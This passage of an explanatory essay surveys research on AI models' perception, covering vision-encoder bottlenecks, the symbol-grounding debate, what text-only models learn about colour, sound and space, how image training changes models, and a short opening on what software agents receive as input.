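| Qwen3.5-27B | 96.9 | 34.8 (44.6 with code tools) |

Qwen3.5-27B still has a vision encoder in front of its language model, so that design doesn't prevent a model from solving the 2024 tests. The tests had been public for some time, and developers may have trained on similar pictures. If they did, the score is weaker evidence of general ability, but it still shows that a model with an encoder can learn to solve the tests.

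BabyVision was harder for the same models. When the task was to trace a line through intersections with other lines, Gemini 3 Pro scored 83.3 percent and most other models scored zero, according to The Decoder's *Even the best AI models fail at visual tasks toddlers handle easily*. On counting three-dimensional blocks, the best model scored 20.5 percent, while people got every answer right. Alibaba Cloud lists overall scores of 49.7 percent for Gemini 3 Pro and 52.3 percent for the largest Qwen3.5 model, the better of that model's two results. Developers have since released stronger models, so these scores don't show the limits of current models.

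### Encoder or language model?

A vision-language model can fail either because its encoder doesn't register something or because its language model doesn't use what the encoder registers. *Diagnosing Bottlenecks in Data Visualization Understanding by Vision-Language Models* (2025) calls these "perceptual" and "extraction" failures and uses probes to tell them apart.

Rahmanzadehgervi and colleagues had used the same approach on two small open models. Probes trained on the encoders' activity counted line crossings with at least 99.47 percent accuracy, while the complete models scored 33 and 38 percent, close to chance. The network connecting each encoder to its language model lost almost none of this information. They concluded that the language models caused the errors.

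This comparison was not quite fair, because each probe had trained on 4,410 examples of the task and the language models had not. It shows that the information was present, but not that it was in a form the language model had learned to use. A second comparison in the same study supports the conclusion better. Two models had identical encoders, but one's language model had 72 billion parameters and the other's had 0.5 billion. The larger model was much better at naming the circled letter in a word.

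Retraining one part of a model gives still better evidence. In *Where Do Vision Language Models Fail at 3D Reasoning?* (2026), twelve models counted the blocks of each colour in pictures of block structures. They were off by 0.80 blocks on average, which is worse than always giving the average count, though five of the models did better than that. After the researchers trained only the language part of one model on 800 examples, the share of pictures in which it counted every colour correctly rose from 3.0 to 68.6 percent. The unchanged encoder must already have supplied most of what the model needed. Similarly, Alghisi, Roccabruna and colleagues (2025), in *[De|Re]constructing VLMs' Reasoning in Counting*, improved counting by up to 21 percent by retraining only the output layer.

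Some failures seem to start in the encoder. *The Visual Insensitivity Gap* (2026) examined images containing evidence that had little effect on a model's answers. Probes on the encoders of six models were less accurate on these images than on a comparison set, where their accuracy was 0.86 to 0.91. The encoders may therefore have represented the decisive details only weakly, though this finding is based on just 83 images.

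In a crowded scene, the encoder may fail to tell objects apart, or the language model may lose the count before it answers. In *Unveiling the Visual Counting Bottleneck in Vision-Language Models* (2026), a model was trained to count up to 99 characters in text but only up to 49 stones in pictures of Go boards. It counted text perfectly up to 99, but its accuracy on stones fell to nearly zero just above 49. The language model's part of the problem grew sharply at 50 stones. It could already produce the word "sixty" but had not learned to connect that number with a picture.

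Probes can mislead researchers about crowded scenes. *The Count Is There, but Misaligned* (2026) trained probes on encoder activity to predict when a model would miscount. The probes did well, but probably because they registered how cluttered an image was, and models make more mistakes on cluttered images. In *Your Vision-Language Model Can't Even Count to 20*, Guo, Huang and colleagues (2025) found that models also often failed when a picture mixed several kinds of shape, even if they
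counted one kind reliably.

A language model's learned associations can also override what is in the image. *Do VLMs Perceive or Recall?* (2026) altered classic visual illusions so that the correct answer changed. For example, if an illusion makes two equal lines look unequal, lengthening one of them makes "equal" the wrong answer. Many models kept giving the answer for the original illusion. Such a change is outside those models' functional umwelt, even if their encoders register it.

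### Patches or training?

Researchers can test whether patches cause a difference from human vision by keeping the patches and changing something else. Most of the failures at counting blocks disappeared when researchers changed only the language model, so patches can't have been their main cause. Texture bias arose in CNNs, which don't cut images into patches, and different training removed most of it.

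Because a vision transformer divides an image into patches of equal size, it processes sky and faces at the same level of detail. Using patches also means that larger images take much more computation, so developers often shrink them. They don't have to, and a model that receives the full street photograph in 16-pixel patches may be able to read the shop sign. A model also needs spare patches to store information in the background, but adding registers stops this storage while leaving the patches unchanged.

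A vision transformer has no eye movements, no second viewpoint and nothing to reach for because it is given a finished picture, not because it divides the picture into patches. A CNN given a finished picture is just as limited.

Bosch and colleagues say that architecture, training data and learning objective all help shape an artificial system's umwelt. The evidence from vision fits this, but training data and learning objective matter more than the division into patches. A patch still contains its pixels, whereas text tokens hide their letters, so a language model has to learn spelling from indirect clues. What a vision model does with the pixels depends largely on what its training rewarded.

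## What text alone teaches about colour, sound and space

A text-only model is trained on text that describes tomatoes as red and red as a warm colour, but it has never received an image of anything red. Philosophers disagree about whether such a model could have the concept of red. Experimenters have measured how much these models can learn about colours, sounds and places from text.

### The grounding arguments

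Grounding is the connection between a word or internal symbol and the thing it stands for. In 1990 the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad asked how the symbols inside a computer could be grounded. He imagined trying to learn Chinese as a first language from a Chinese–Chinese dictionary. Every unknown word leads to a definition made of more unknown words, so the learner never gets from words to things. Harnad thought symbols had to be grounded through the senses, so "red" would mean something to a machine only if it could connect the word with seeing the colour.

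Emily Bender and Alexander Koller adapted the argument to language models in 2020. In their version, two people stranded on separate islands send each other messages through an undersea telegraph cable. A very intelligent octopus taps the cable, learns the patterns in the signals, then cuts the cable and sends the replies itself. The octopus has never encountered a coconut, so its messages about coconuts seem to mean nothing to it.

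Bender and Koller predicted that the octopus would reveal its lack of understanding if someone asked it how to build a coconut catapult. Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023), in *The Vector Grounding Problem*, reply that language models often answer such questions plausibly. That prediction was the testable part of the argument, and without it the argument rests on the intuition that the octopus's words are meaningless, however well it uses them.

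Coelho Mollo and Millière also reject Harnad's remedy. They argue that a machine that links the word "dog" to a stored image of a dog has only linked one internal representation to another, and something must still connect the image to dogs. They imagine a network that learns to continue recordings from implants, which capture everything millions of people see, hear and do. The network would have rich links between words and sights and sounds, but no more direct contact with dogs than a language model has.

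On Coelho Mollo and Millière's account, a representation needs the right causes and the right history. Smoke carries information about fire because fire causes it, but smoke doesn't represent fire until some system uses it as a sign. The system must also be able to get things wrong. Evolution selected certain neurons in the brain because they respond to edges, so firing when there is no edge is an error. Coelho Mollo and Millière think training can give a language model's internal states a similar history, particularly when people rate its answers. For example, if raters reward a model for correctly writing that ripe tomatoes are red, they select whatever internal state produced the answer, and they do so partly because of a fact about tomatoes.

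This is a plausible account of how a model's word "red" could be about red. It doesn't imply that the model understands red as a sighted person does, and Coelho Mollo and Millière do not claim that the model understands anything.

In *Does Thought Require Sensory Grounding?* (2024), the philosopher David Chalmers imagines an AI system with no input that judges that one plus one is two and proves that there are infinitely many primes. Such a system seems conceivable, and he holds that what is conceivable is possible unless something rules it out. Enactivists would rule this system out because they think all meaning depends on a living body. Chalmers grants that some concepts may depend on the body or on action, but he sees little reason to think that "two" does.

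Chalmers makes an exception for colours. A thinker that can read and write but has no other senses would be like Mary, the scientist in a well-known thought experiment who has learned all about colour in a black-and-white room but has never seen any. Mary can use the word "red" correctly by deferring to people who see colour, much as someone who can't tell an elm from a beech can still talk about elms. She can also use it correctly by knowing red's place in a structure, as closer to orange than to green. Chalmers calls this a partial grasp of the concept, and he thinks a language model could have no more than that, if it can think at all.

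Harnad and Chalmers therefore disagree much more about "two" than about "red". Both think that someone who has never seen red is missing something. The experiments on text-only models concern knowledge of how colours, sounds and places are related, which Mary could have.

### Colour words and colour space

In *Can Language Models Encode Perceptual Structure Without Grounding?*, Abdou, Kulmizev and colleagues (2021) compared colour words with CIELAB, a colour space in which the distance between two colours roughly matches how different they look to people. They took the 18 most common names that 51 English speakers had given to 330 colour chips and calculated each name's average position in CIELAB. They then gave BERT, an early language model, sentences such as "I have a red skirt" and measured how similar its internal activity was for different colour words.

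The colour similarities from BERT and CIELAB had a rank correlation of up to 0.24 for these sentences. At a correlation of 0.24, when two pairs of colours are compared, the same pair is more alike by both measures about 62 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent by chance.

In another test, Abdou and colleagues trained a regression to predict a chip's position in CIELAB from the embeddings of the names people had given it. BERT scored 0.76, where 1 would be nearly perfect, but simple counts of which words occur together scored 0.70 to 0.72. Even arbitrary lists of numbers for the 18 names could have scored well, because people's choices of names already show roughly where a chip belongs. The modest correlation is therefore better evidence that the model arranges colours as people see them.

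Roma Patel and Ellie Pavlick (2022) tested GPT-3, a larger model. According to Coelho Mollo and Millière, they gave it the names of some colours with their codes, which specify the amounts of red, green and blue light a screen uses to display them. GPT-3 then produced good codes for other colours. Many web pages list such codes, so it may have memorised some of them.

Memory is a less likely explanation for GPT-3's results in Patel and Pavlick's test of directions. They drew small grids in text characters and labelled the position of one character with words such as "left" or "north". GPT-3 could extend the labels to new grids and new directions, even after they had rotated the grid. It had to use the relations between the directions, because the usual position of "north" on a page would have given the wrong answer.

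Newer models do not match human colour space much better. Loyola, Marrese-Taylor and Hoyos-Idrobo (2026), in *Probing the Geometry of Color Representations in Multilingual Language Models*, gave five text-only models thousands of descriptions people had written for colours on a screen. They compared the models' activity with CIELAB, a colour space based on human vision, using CKA, a similarity measure on which a perfect match scores 1. For descriptions containing a basic colour word, such as "bright red", the best layer of each model scored between 0.31 and 0.41. For descriptions without one, such as "dull teal", the best score was about 0.1.

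The match was closest at or just after the input embeddings, before much processing, and by the last layer it had fallen to 0.16 or less even for basic colour words. Loyola and colleagues explain that the later layers prepare the next word, which requires much besides colour. Some information about colour can remain even when the score is low. In the sixth layer of one model, a probe could tell warm colours from cool ones 96.7 percent of the time, although this is an easy distinction for anything that separates "red" from "blue".

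The models' arrangement of colours agreed better across languages than with CIELAB. Loyola and colleagues conclude that text-only models learn how people talk about colour, not how they perceive it. But the two are hard to separate, because speakers of Korean and Polish have the same kind of eyes, which may be one reason they talk about colours in similar ways.

### How text can contain a colour wheel

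Violet and red light are at opposite ends of the visible spectrum, yet people see the two colours as fairly close. People therefore arrange hues in a circle, which reflects how the human eye and brain process light. In both CIELAB and BERT, violet's nearest neighbours included purple, pink and orange, so BERT had learned something about human vision that does not follow from the physics of light alone.

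*Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* explains how word counts can produce a circle, using the months of the year. Suppose that how often two months occur together in text depends only on how far apart they are in the calendar. The paper proves that the embeddings then vary in waves, and that the two longest waves place month *m* at

(cos 30°*m*, sin 30°*m*)

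apart from a constant. The similarity of two months is the cosine of the angle between them. January and February are 30° apart, with a similarity of 0.87, and so are January and December, although their numbers are 1 and 12. January and July are opposite each other, with a similarity of −1.

The circle of months remained even when the researchers deleted every sentence that mentioned two months. The use of many other words also varies with the season, so the words around a month's name still indicate its place in the year. The paper treats the colour wheel as another such cycle. "Red" and "orange" can end up close together because both occur near "sunset" and "autumn leaves", even if nobody writes that they look alike.

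### Sounds, tastes and similarity ratings

Marjieh, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2023), in *Large language models predict human sensory judgments across six modalities*, asked models directly how similar two sensations are. A prompt contained written specifications of two stimuli, such as the codes of two colours, and three examples of human ratings. The model answered with a number from 0 to 1. The researchers averaged ten answers for each pair and compared the results with people's judgments of the real stimuli:

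| Domain | Stimuli | Highest correlation with people |
|---|---|---|
| Pitch | 25 tones over two octaves | 0.92 |
| Loudness | 8 tones from 71.1 to 74.6 decibels | 0.89 |
| Colour | 14 colours | 0.89 |
| Consonants | 16 recorded consonants | 0.57 |
| Taste | 10 flavours, such as sugar and quinine | 0.54 |
| Timbre | 12 musical instruments | 0.42 |

The score for consonants is better than it looks, because agreement between two halves of the human raters was only 0.46. The human ratings for pitch and consonants were also new, so they could not have been in the models' training data.

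Some of the higher scores may require little knowledge of sensation. The tones in the loudness test differed only in level, so anyone who knows that 71.1 is closer to 72 than to 74.6 could rate them sensibly. Similarly, the colour code for pure red specifies only red light, and the code for purple specifies blue and a good deal of red, so part of the colour wheel that Marjieh and colleagues recovered was already in the prompt.

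People hear two notes an octave apart as alike, although many other notes are closer in frequency. The models' pitch ratings also rose sharply at 12 semitones, or one octave. When Marjieh and colleagues plotted one model's ratings in three dimensions, the notes formed a spiral that turned once per octave, as they do in human data. When asked to explain its ratings, GPT-4 referred to octaves and frequency ratios. A person deaf from birth who had studied music theory could have given the same ratings for the same reasons.

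GPT-4 was also trained on images, but that probably doesn't explain its advantage over the older models, which was no larger for colour than for pitch. Its use of colour names depended on the language of the prompt. Russian has separate everyday words for dark blue (*siniy*) and light blue (*goluboy*), and when prompted in Russian, GPT-4 mostly used *siniy* for darker colours and *goluboy* for lighter ones, as Russian speakers do. In other cases it differed from people, for example by choosing "turquoise" as the main name for 46 of the 330 colour chips, compared with 15 for English speakers.

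### Maps without a "here"

Models can also learn where places are. Gurnee and Tegmark's *Language Models Represent Space and Time* (2023) reports probes that located places more accurately from Llama-2's activity than Barenholtz could from word vectors. With the largest model, the probes accounted for 91 percent of the variation in location for places around the world and 86 percent for places in the United States, but only 36 percent for places in New York City. Similar probes accounted for 84 percent of the variation in the years historical figures died.

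Gurnee and Tegmark saw that such a probe could succeed even if the model contained no map. If the model represented only which country a place is in, the probe could learn each country's position from its training examples and put every place near the middle of the right country. To check for this, they trained probes on all countries but one and tested them on the missing one. For each place, they measured error as the share of places whose predicted positions were closer to its true position than its own predicted position was. The error was 0.07 in the ordinary test and 0.16 for missing countries, while guessing would give 0.5. The probes tended to place a missing country in the right direction from the others, but not in the right spot.

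They called this weak evidence for a map, and later work gives reason for more caution. Barenholtz calculated that country alone accounts for 96 or 97 percent of the variation in places' coordinates. When he left out whole continents, the probes of both Llama-2 and word vectors did worse than always guessing the average position of the missing places.

Llama-2 does contain some finer geographic detail. In one of his comparisons, half of its predictions were within about 760 kilometres of the right place, compared with about 3,500 kilometres for ordinary word vectors. Gurnee and Tegmark also found single neurons whose activity follows location or date, and they altered such neurons to check that the model uses them.

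Even a perfect map of this kind would differ from an animal's sense of space. A tick senses warmth a few steps from its own position. A text-only model can place Lisbon west of Madrid, but its map doesn't include the model's own position, and its actions don't bring it closer to anything on the map.

### Telling a model to see

In *Words That Make Language Models Perceive*, Wang, Isola and Cheung (2025) changed a model's activity by asking it to imagine a sensation. They gave the text-only model Qwen3-32B captions of 1,024 images from Wikipedia and let it write 128 more tokens about each. One prompt told the model to "see" the caption, another told it to "hear" it, and a third gave no such cue. The researchers averaged the model's activity over the text it wrote, then compared each caption's nearest neighbours with those of its image in a vision model, as Huh and colleagues had done. For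 sounds, they used captioned recordings and an audio model.

Telling the language model to "see" a caption brought it closer to the vision model and moved it away from the audio model, and telling it to "hear" did the opposite. The caption "Nasi goreng Pattaya" shows how this happens. Without a cue, the model wrote about where the dish is popular, and the caption's neighbours included an Asian lizard and a cultural centre in South Korea. When told to "see" the caption, the model described fried rice, an omelette and sauce, and the neighbours became other plates of food.

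The effect depended on the descriptions the model wrote, and it shrank when Wang and colleagues removed the sensory words from them. Adding ten random visual words to each caption made the match worse, so the words had to suit the scene. The cue also had no such effect when the model only read the caption without writing anything.

The paper's title claims more than its findings support, because the language model received no images or sound. It wrote down what such a dish usually looks like and then used its own description, much as a model can spell out a word before counting the letters. If the cook in the photograph had left out the omelette, the model would have described one anyway. When another Qwen3 model answered questions about images from captions alone, telling it to imagine seeing the scene raised its score only from 64.8 to 67.1 percent.

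Some evidence also suggests that text-only models are weakest on sensory knowledge. Wang and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Xu and colleagues in which models rated words on many qualities. The models' ratings were closest to people's ratings on qualities unrelated to the senses or movement.

### People blind from birth

People blind from birth are the closest human comparison, since they too learn about colour without seeing it. Abdou and colleagues point out that they know a good deal about which colours are alike. *Analyzing the Roles of Language and Vision in Learning from Limited Data* (2024) cites several studies in which their understanding of many visual concepts was similar to that of sighted people. The results on spatial tasks are mixed, according to *Language Models Don't Learn the Physical Manifestation of Language* (2024).

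*Does Visual Grounding Enhance the Understanding of Embodied Knowledge* (2025) explains that blind people learn what things look like partly from what others say and partly by inference. In one study it cites, blind participants had much more trouble than sighted ones in sorting animals by colour. This is surprising if people learn such facts mainly by being told, because it is easier to say that flamingos are pink than to describe their outline. A likely explanation is that colour is harder to infer. Someone who learns that an animal is a bird can work out that it has wings and a beak, but not that it is pink.

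If a blind person can know that orange is between red and yellow, then knowing how colours are related does not require seeing them, which helps the case for text-only models. But a blind person has touch, hearing and other senses, so a language model is not in the same position. John Locke wrote in the seventeenth century of a blind man who decided that scarlet must be like the sound of a trumpet. The man was wrong about scarlet, but he had heard trumpets and knew what it is for a sensation to be bold or sharp. As far as anyone has shown, a text-only model has no sensations to start from.

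### Relations between sensations

Research on pain shows why none of these experiments can establish that a model senses anything. In 2026 Tagliabue and colleagues gave 25 language models sentences such as "The knife slices into my finger. I feel:" and found a direction in each model's activity that separates painful situations from other ones. Barenholtz repeated the test with averaged word vectors. Given one sentence about pain and one from the comparison set, this method scored the painful one higher 85 to 88 percent of the time, compared with 91 to 100 percent for the language models. The language models were also clearly better at telling pain from intense pleasure.

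Nobody thinks a fixed table of word vectors feels pain, so if such a table can pass much of a test, passing that test is not evidence of feeling. The same applies to colour and place, where word counts also reproduce part of what language models do. Tagliabue and colleagues also changed their models' output by strengthening the pain direction. This is evidence that the models use the distinction, but a system could use it without feeling anything.

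The experiments show that text contains a lot of information about how human sensations are related, and that models can learn and use some of it. A text-only model can identify the colour between red and yellow or the note an octave above middle C. Its functional umwelt therefore includes the differences between colour words and much of what people have written about how colours compare, but not the colours themselves.

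## What changes when images and sound are added

A text-only model's concept of velvet comes entirely from what people have written about velvet. If its developers train it on photographs, it may form a different concept, or it may keep the old one and learn to recognise velvet in pictures. The outcome depends partly on how the developers add the images.

### Attaching an encoder or training on everything at once

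Most developers start with a finished language model and attach a separately trained image encoder through a small connecting network. Training adjusts this network until a photograph of a lemon leads the model to write "lemon". Sound can be added the same way, with an encoder that turns short stretches of a recording into embeddings.

In effect, training translates images into the concepts the language model already learned from text. Some developers keep the language model's own parameters fixed during this step, so its text concepts can't change, and it responds to any written prompt exactly as it did before.

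The alternative is to train one model on text and images from the beginning. *Scaling Native Multimodal Pre-Training From Scratch* (Wu, Wu et al., 2026) describes models trained this way, without a separate image encoder. A single layer turns each patch of 32 by 32 pixels into an embedding, and the same network then processes both patches and words. The network can therefore form its concept of a lemon from recipes and photographs together.

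Joint training makes a single space of concepts possible but doesn't guarantee one. *Towards Physics of Multimodal Pretraining* (2026) tested which parts of a network text and images should share. Besides its attention layers, a network has feed-forward layers, which process each token separately. When text and images shared both types of layer, the model did worse at each than a model trained on that one alone. When they shared attention but had separate feed-forward layers, it did better at both. (This experiment used very simple data, such as images of a single colour.)

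In *Beyond Language Modeling*, Tong, Fan and colleagues (2026) trained a model with many small feed-forward networks, called experts, and the model learned which ones to use for each token. The experts came to specialise in text or images without anyone assigning them to either.

It also matters when images are introduced during training. *Towards Physics of Multimodal Pretraining* compared five models with the same total amount of training. One received text and images from the start, and the others first trained on 200 to 800 billion tokens of text. The later the images were introduced, the worse the models did on most visual tests. In a related experiment, models with a longer text-only phase gave less attention to the image when captioning it, which the paper calls "vision laziness". This may help explain why some vision-language models give the textbook answer to an altered optical illusion.

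### Do pictures and words activate the same features?

Some features inside a model respond to both text and images. In 2024, researchers at Anthropic found a feature in Claude 3 Sonnet that responded to written mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge and also to photographs of it, although they had used only text to find the model's features. So the processing of text and images overlaps somewhere in the network. This doesn't show that a model can use everything it learns from text when it processes images, or vice versa.

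*Towards Physics of Multimodal Pretraining* tested this with computer-generated scenes of simple objects. A model learned to describe the scenes and answer questions about them, and also to draw scenes from written descriptions. The researchers removed one concept, such as yellow, from one of these tasks and left it in the other. They then compared the model with one that had never encountered the concept in either task:

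| Concept | Does describing it help the model draw it? | Does drawing it help the model describe it? |
|---|---|---|
| Colour | No | No |
| Shape | No | No |
| Position relative to another object | Somewhat | Hardly |
| Size | Somewhat | Hardly |
| Number of objects | Somewhat | Slightly |

A model could therefore answer questions about yellow objects and still be unable to draw one. This suggests that the tasks do not all use a single concept of yellow. But the tasks were not completely separate. When the researchers put the missing concept back and continued training, models that had already drawn a colour or shape learned to recognise it faster than models that had never encountered it. Their average accuracy during this further training was higher by 0.13 to 0.27. Models that could already recognise a colour did not learn to draw it any faster. These results are rough, since the researchers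 tested each concept with only 100 prompts or questions and used another model to judge the drawings.

Reasoning seems to carry over between modalities more easily than perception does. *Text-Centric Post-Training for Omni-Modal Reasoning* (2026) took a model that accepts text, images and sound and trained it further on written reasoning problems alone. Its reasoning about sound and video improved by about two points more than that of a model given the full training on audio and video, but its perception got worse. One would expect this if the model handles a problem in much the same way whatever its source, but depends on separate skills to register what is in a recording.

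### How models rate words

If training on images changes a model's concepts, it should also change how the model rates words, especially for what things look like. *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features* (Xu, Peng and colleagues, 2025) compared how people and four models rated about 4,400 words. Seven of the ratings had no direct link to the senses, such as how pleasant a word is. Six were about the senses, including the sense of one's own inner state. One of these was how much people experience "flower" by smelling. The other five were about movements of body parts. GPT-3.5 and PaLM were trained on text alone, and GPT-4 and Gemini on text and images.

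The researchers measured how far agreement between a model and a person fell short of agreement between two people. Some of their results are below, in standard deviations. A negative number means the model agreed with a person more closely than another person did.

| Property | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | PaLM | Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pleasantness | −0.61 | −0.79 | −0.17 | −0.49 |
| Ease of imagining | 1.60 | −0.71 | 2.14 | 0.61 |
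| Sight | 1.44 | −0.47 | 2.10 | 1.79 |
| Touch | 1.25 | −0.43 | 3.98 | 3.84 |
| Taste | 2.79 | 0.05 | 5.46 | 5.03 |
| Hand and arm movement | 1.16 | −0.40 | 2.19 | 1.85 |
| Foot and leg movement | 1.11 | 0.18 | 2.28 | 2.16 |

All four models rated pleasantness much as people do, but only GPT-4 came close to people's ratings on the senses. The models trained on images generally gave ratings closer to people's, and they improved most on properties related to sight. Xu and colleagues measured how strongly people's ratings of each property correlated with their ratings for sight. The strength of this correlation accounted for 70 percent of the variation in improvement between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and for 26 percent between PaLM and Gemini.

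Images can't be the whole explanation. By the measure in the table, GPT-4 also nearly closed the gap on taste, which photographs don't show. It was newer and stronger in many other ways, and Xu and colleagues acknowledge that they could not isolate the effect of image training. They also report that DeepSeek-V3, a text model, did about as well as GPT-4, which is good evidence that a model can reach that level without images.

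The ratings are also an indirect measure of a model's own concepts. When the researchers asked the model how much it experienced a word through the senses, the reply was that it had no body, so they asked how much "human beings" experience the word that way. A model can learn that answer from people's descriptions.

### Choosing the odd one out

In *Human-like object concept representations emerge naturally in multimodal large language models*, Du, Fu and colleagues (2024) used a task that does not mention the senses. They presented three objects at a time from a set of 1,854 and asked which was least like the other two. ChatGPT-3.5 received written definitions of the objects, while Gemini Pro Vision received photographs. The researchers collected 4.7 million choices from each model to compare with a similar number from people.

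From these choices, the researchers worked out which properties each model relied on. Their method gives every object a list of numbers that are never negative, one for each property, and adjusts them until they predict the choices. The similarity of objects *i* and *j* is *x*ᵢ · *x*ⱼ, the sum of the products of their numbers. The predicted probability that *k* is the odd one out is

exp(*x*ᵢ · *x*ⱼ) / [exp(*x*ᵢ · *x*ⱼ) + exp(*x*ᵢ · *x*ₖ) + exp(*x*ⱼ · *x*ₖ)]

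Suppose objects have only two properties, being food and being round. An orange is (1, 1), a banana is (1, 0) and a tennis ball is (0, 1). The banana and the ball then each have a 42 percent chance of being chosen as the odd one out. If the chooser ignored roundness, the ball's chance would rise to 58 percent and the banana's would fall to 21 percent. Enough of these choices therefore reveal whether roundness matters to the chooser.

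Du and colleagues kept 66 properties for each model, to match the 66 that earlier research had found in people. In ChatGPT-3.5, 31 of them correlated strongly with a human property, compared with 42 in Gemini Pro Vision. Both models had properties for animals, food and vehicles, but only Gemini Pro Vision had clear counterparts to human properties such as roundness and graininess. Neither model had a property for red or black, though people did. Despite the photographs, Gemini Pro Vision's properties placed objects in the right one of 18 categories 78.3 percent of the time, compared with 83.4 percent for ChatGPT-3.5's.

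The missing colours are surprising because the model received colour photographs. But the method finds what a model relies on when it isn't told which properties to compare, so a model that ignores colour in this task may still be able to name the colour of a car. Du and colleagues suggest that a prompt emphasising a property such as "red" could bring the model's choices closer to people's.

The difference between 31 and 42 is weak evidence that image training changed the models' concepts, because different companies made the two models and one of them had information about the objects' appearance during the test. A dictionary definition of a cushion doesn't include the colour or texture of the cushion in a particular photograph. Du and colleagues found that a language model also agreed better with people when it was given more detailed descriptions of the photographs, without further training.

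Sanders, Dickson and colleagues (2025), in *Vision-language models learn the geometry of human perceptual space*, likewise found that vision-language models judge the similarity of natural objects using much the same main dimensions as people do. Finding out whether training on images also changes how models process words requires a test without images.

### The same model with and without images

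The best such tests use only written questions to compare a language model with a vision-language model built from it. *Does Visual Grounding Enhance the Understanding of Embodied Knowledge* did this with 1,400 questions that people can answer by imagining a sensation or movement, such as whether frying fish is louder than steaming it. In four pairs of models, image training raised the score by 1.6 to 3.4 points, with an average of 2.3. The better model of the best pair scored 63.9 percent, while people scored 86 percent. Nearly all the models did worse on visual questions than on questions about the other senses, especially when the answer required mentally rotating or folding a shape.

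A second test in the same study compared the embeddings of words for sensations. A model passed an item if, for example, it placed "small" nearer to "little" than to "big". Models trained on images did no better overall than the language models they came from. The text-only BERT had the highest score, 72.2 percent, and a version of it trained on images scored 64.2 percent.

*Vision-and-Language Training Helps Deploy Taxonomic Knowledge but Does Not Fundamentally Alter It* (Qin, Varghese and colleagues, 2025) looked for changes in how models organise categories. The researchers turned photographs into written scenes, such as one with a dog on a yellow surfboard, and asked models questions such as whether the scene contained any mammals. In six of seven pairs of models, the one with image training did better. Most of these models did little better than chance when given the questions without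 the scenes, so they had not simply memorised the answers.

The models' knowledge of categories had barely changed, though. In most pairs, the two models did about equally well when asked directly whether a dog is a mammal. The researchers also measured the similarities among a large set of nouns in each model, and these correlated at 0.95 to 0.99 between the two models in a pair. The change was in how the models used this knowledge. In the pair examined most closely, the model with image training separated questions about the right category more clearly from questions about a wrong one. It also did better with categories whose members look alike, such as horses and their relatives, than with varied ones such as animals. Qin and colleagues treat this link to appearance as preliminary, but it would explain how training on images could help with a task that contains no images.

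These comparisons support the view that a model which has read enough already has most of the concepts that images could give it. But they test it only weakly, because all the vision-language models began with concepts from text and may have made little use of the images. Wu and colleagues avoided this problem by including images from the start of training. They trained every model on 250 billion tokens of text, and some also on up to 75 billion tokens of images and accompanying text. On 16 written tests, the models did about equally well on average. But the models trained on the most images were better at finding routes through mazes and working out positions on maps, even though both tasks were given entirely in words. This advantage was small in models with about 100 million active parameters and grew with model size, up to 3 billion.

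This is the best evidence that images can improve how a model handles a concept in text. The result is plausible because a photograph shows every object's position relative to the others, while a writer mentions only a few of those positions. The captions may also have helped, since they added text about the images to the training data. Solving more mazes doesn't show that a model thinks about space as people do.

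For most other concepts, images seem mainly to add information that a model can use when it receives a picture. In *Mid-Training Language Models on Raw Video* (2026), researchers trained a small language model to predict the next part of a video, without captions. They then gave this model and a copy without the video training the same training on images and text. The video-trained model scored 2.9 points higher on video tests and 5.1 points higher on image tests.

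### Gains and losses in language

Adding images to training can make a model slightly better or worse at language for reasons unrelated to what the images show. *Towards Physics of Multimodal Pretraining* demonstrates this with perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text. Perplexity is *e* raised to the average of −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gives the correct token, so a model that always gave it a probability of 1/16 would have a perplexity of 16. Training on images of a single colour lowered the model's perplexity by 0.211, and training on random visual noise lowered it by 0.183. Single-colour images and noise contain almost no information about the things words describe, so a small improvement in predicting text does not show that a model has acquired better concepts. Ordinary photographs raised perplexity by 0.075, which the paper attributes to photographs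 being complicated enough to compete with text for the model's limited capacity.

Captions can also make a model worse at predicting text. When Tong and colleagues added silent video frames to a fixed amount of training text, the model predicted web text slightly better than a text-only model did. Adding captioned images made its predictions worse, and the sets of captions that differed most from ordinary prose worsened them the most. All the models with visual training did slightly worse than the text-only model on a second collection of text, which was less like the training data.

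*Loop Before You Leap* (2026) separated the effect of images from that of their captions more directly, by training a small model on the same text with and without the images. Its score on a grammar test was 1.85 points higher with images, on average over three runs, but the 95 percent confidence interval ran from −1.67 to 5.37, so the true effect could be zero. Changes in the text explained much of the difference between the multimodal and text-only models.

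Sound has no clear effect on language either. The *Qwen3-Omni Technical Report* (2025) compares a model trained on text, images and sound with one of the same size trained on the same text alone, and reports no loss of language ability. The *Qwen3.5-Omni Technical Report* (2026) describes its larger model as "on par" with a text-only counterpart, but the model scored lower on ten of the twelve tests of knowledge, instruction following, long texts and reasoning. Most of the differences were under three points, and the largest was five points, on a test of long texts. This comparison is less informative than the earlier one because the two models were also trained differently after the first stage.

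### Touch and movement

Xu and colleagues compared which words models and people treated as similar. Agreement was weakest for ratings of movement in the OpenAI models, while in the Google models it was about as weak for movement as for the senses. They offer two possible explanations. People may rarely describe their movements in detail, since someone who writes that a woman kicked a ball has no reason to add what her hips were doing. Or knowledge of movement may depend more on having a body than knowledge of colour does.

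GPT-4's ratings for touch and for the hand and arm nevertheless agreed with people's ratings as closely as people's ratings agreed with one another. GPT-4 had neither touch sensors nor arms, so text and images must have been enough for these ratings. Adding touch sensors to a robot might therefore improve its ratings less than one would expect, because the model can already write that velvet is soft. The sensors would, however, let the robot tell velvet from sandpaper in the dark.

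A model can learn from video how a scene changes as a camera moves, which is part of what it would learn by moving a body. Tong and colleagues trained models on navigation recordings, each paired with a written command, to predict what the camera would show after a turn or a step forward. Most of this ability came from training on ordinary video, and the recordings with commands added little. But someone else chose the camera's route, and the models' wrong predictions never caused a collision.

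Robot models choose movements. Google's RT-2, for example, turns camera images and written instructions into commands for a robot arm. Other researchers have trained language models on readings from touch sensors. A robot that picks up a cup can use what it sees, but its concept of a cup may not have changed. To find out, researchers could train one copy of a model on a robot's camera images, touch readings and movements, and a second copy on the images alone. If the first copy then answered written questions about gripping, pushing and velvet more like people than the second did, touch and movement would be the likely reason.

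## What agents perceive and change through tools and screens

Most AI systems that act do so through software rather than robots. An AI agent is a model that uses tools in a loop, choosing each action after it receives the result of the last one. A coding agent, for example, can read a program, change it and run it.

### What an agent receives and what it can do

Much of an agent's input is text. When it runs a command, it gets the output or an error message, and when it opens a file, it gets some or all of the contents. On a website, it may get the page's structure, the nested list of headings, links and buttons that a browser uses to draw the page.

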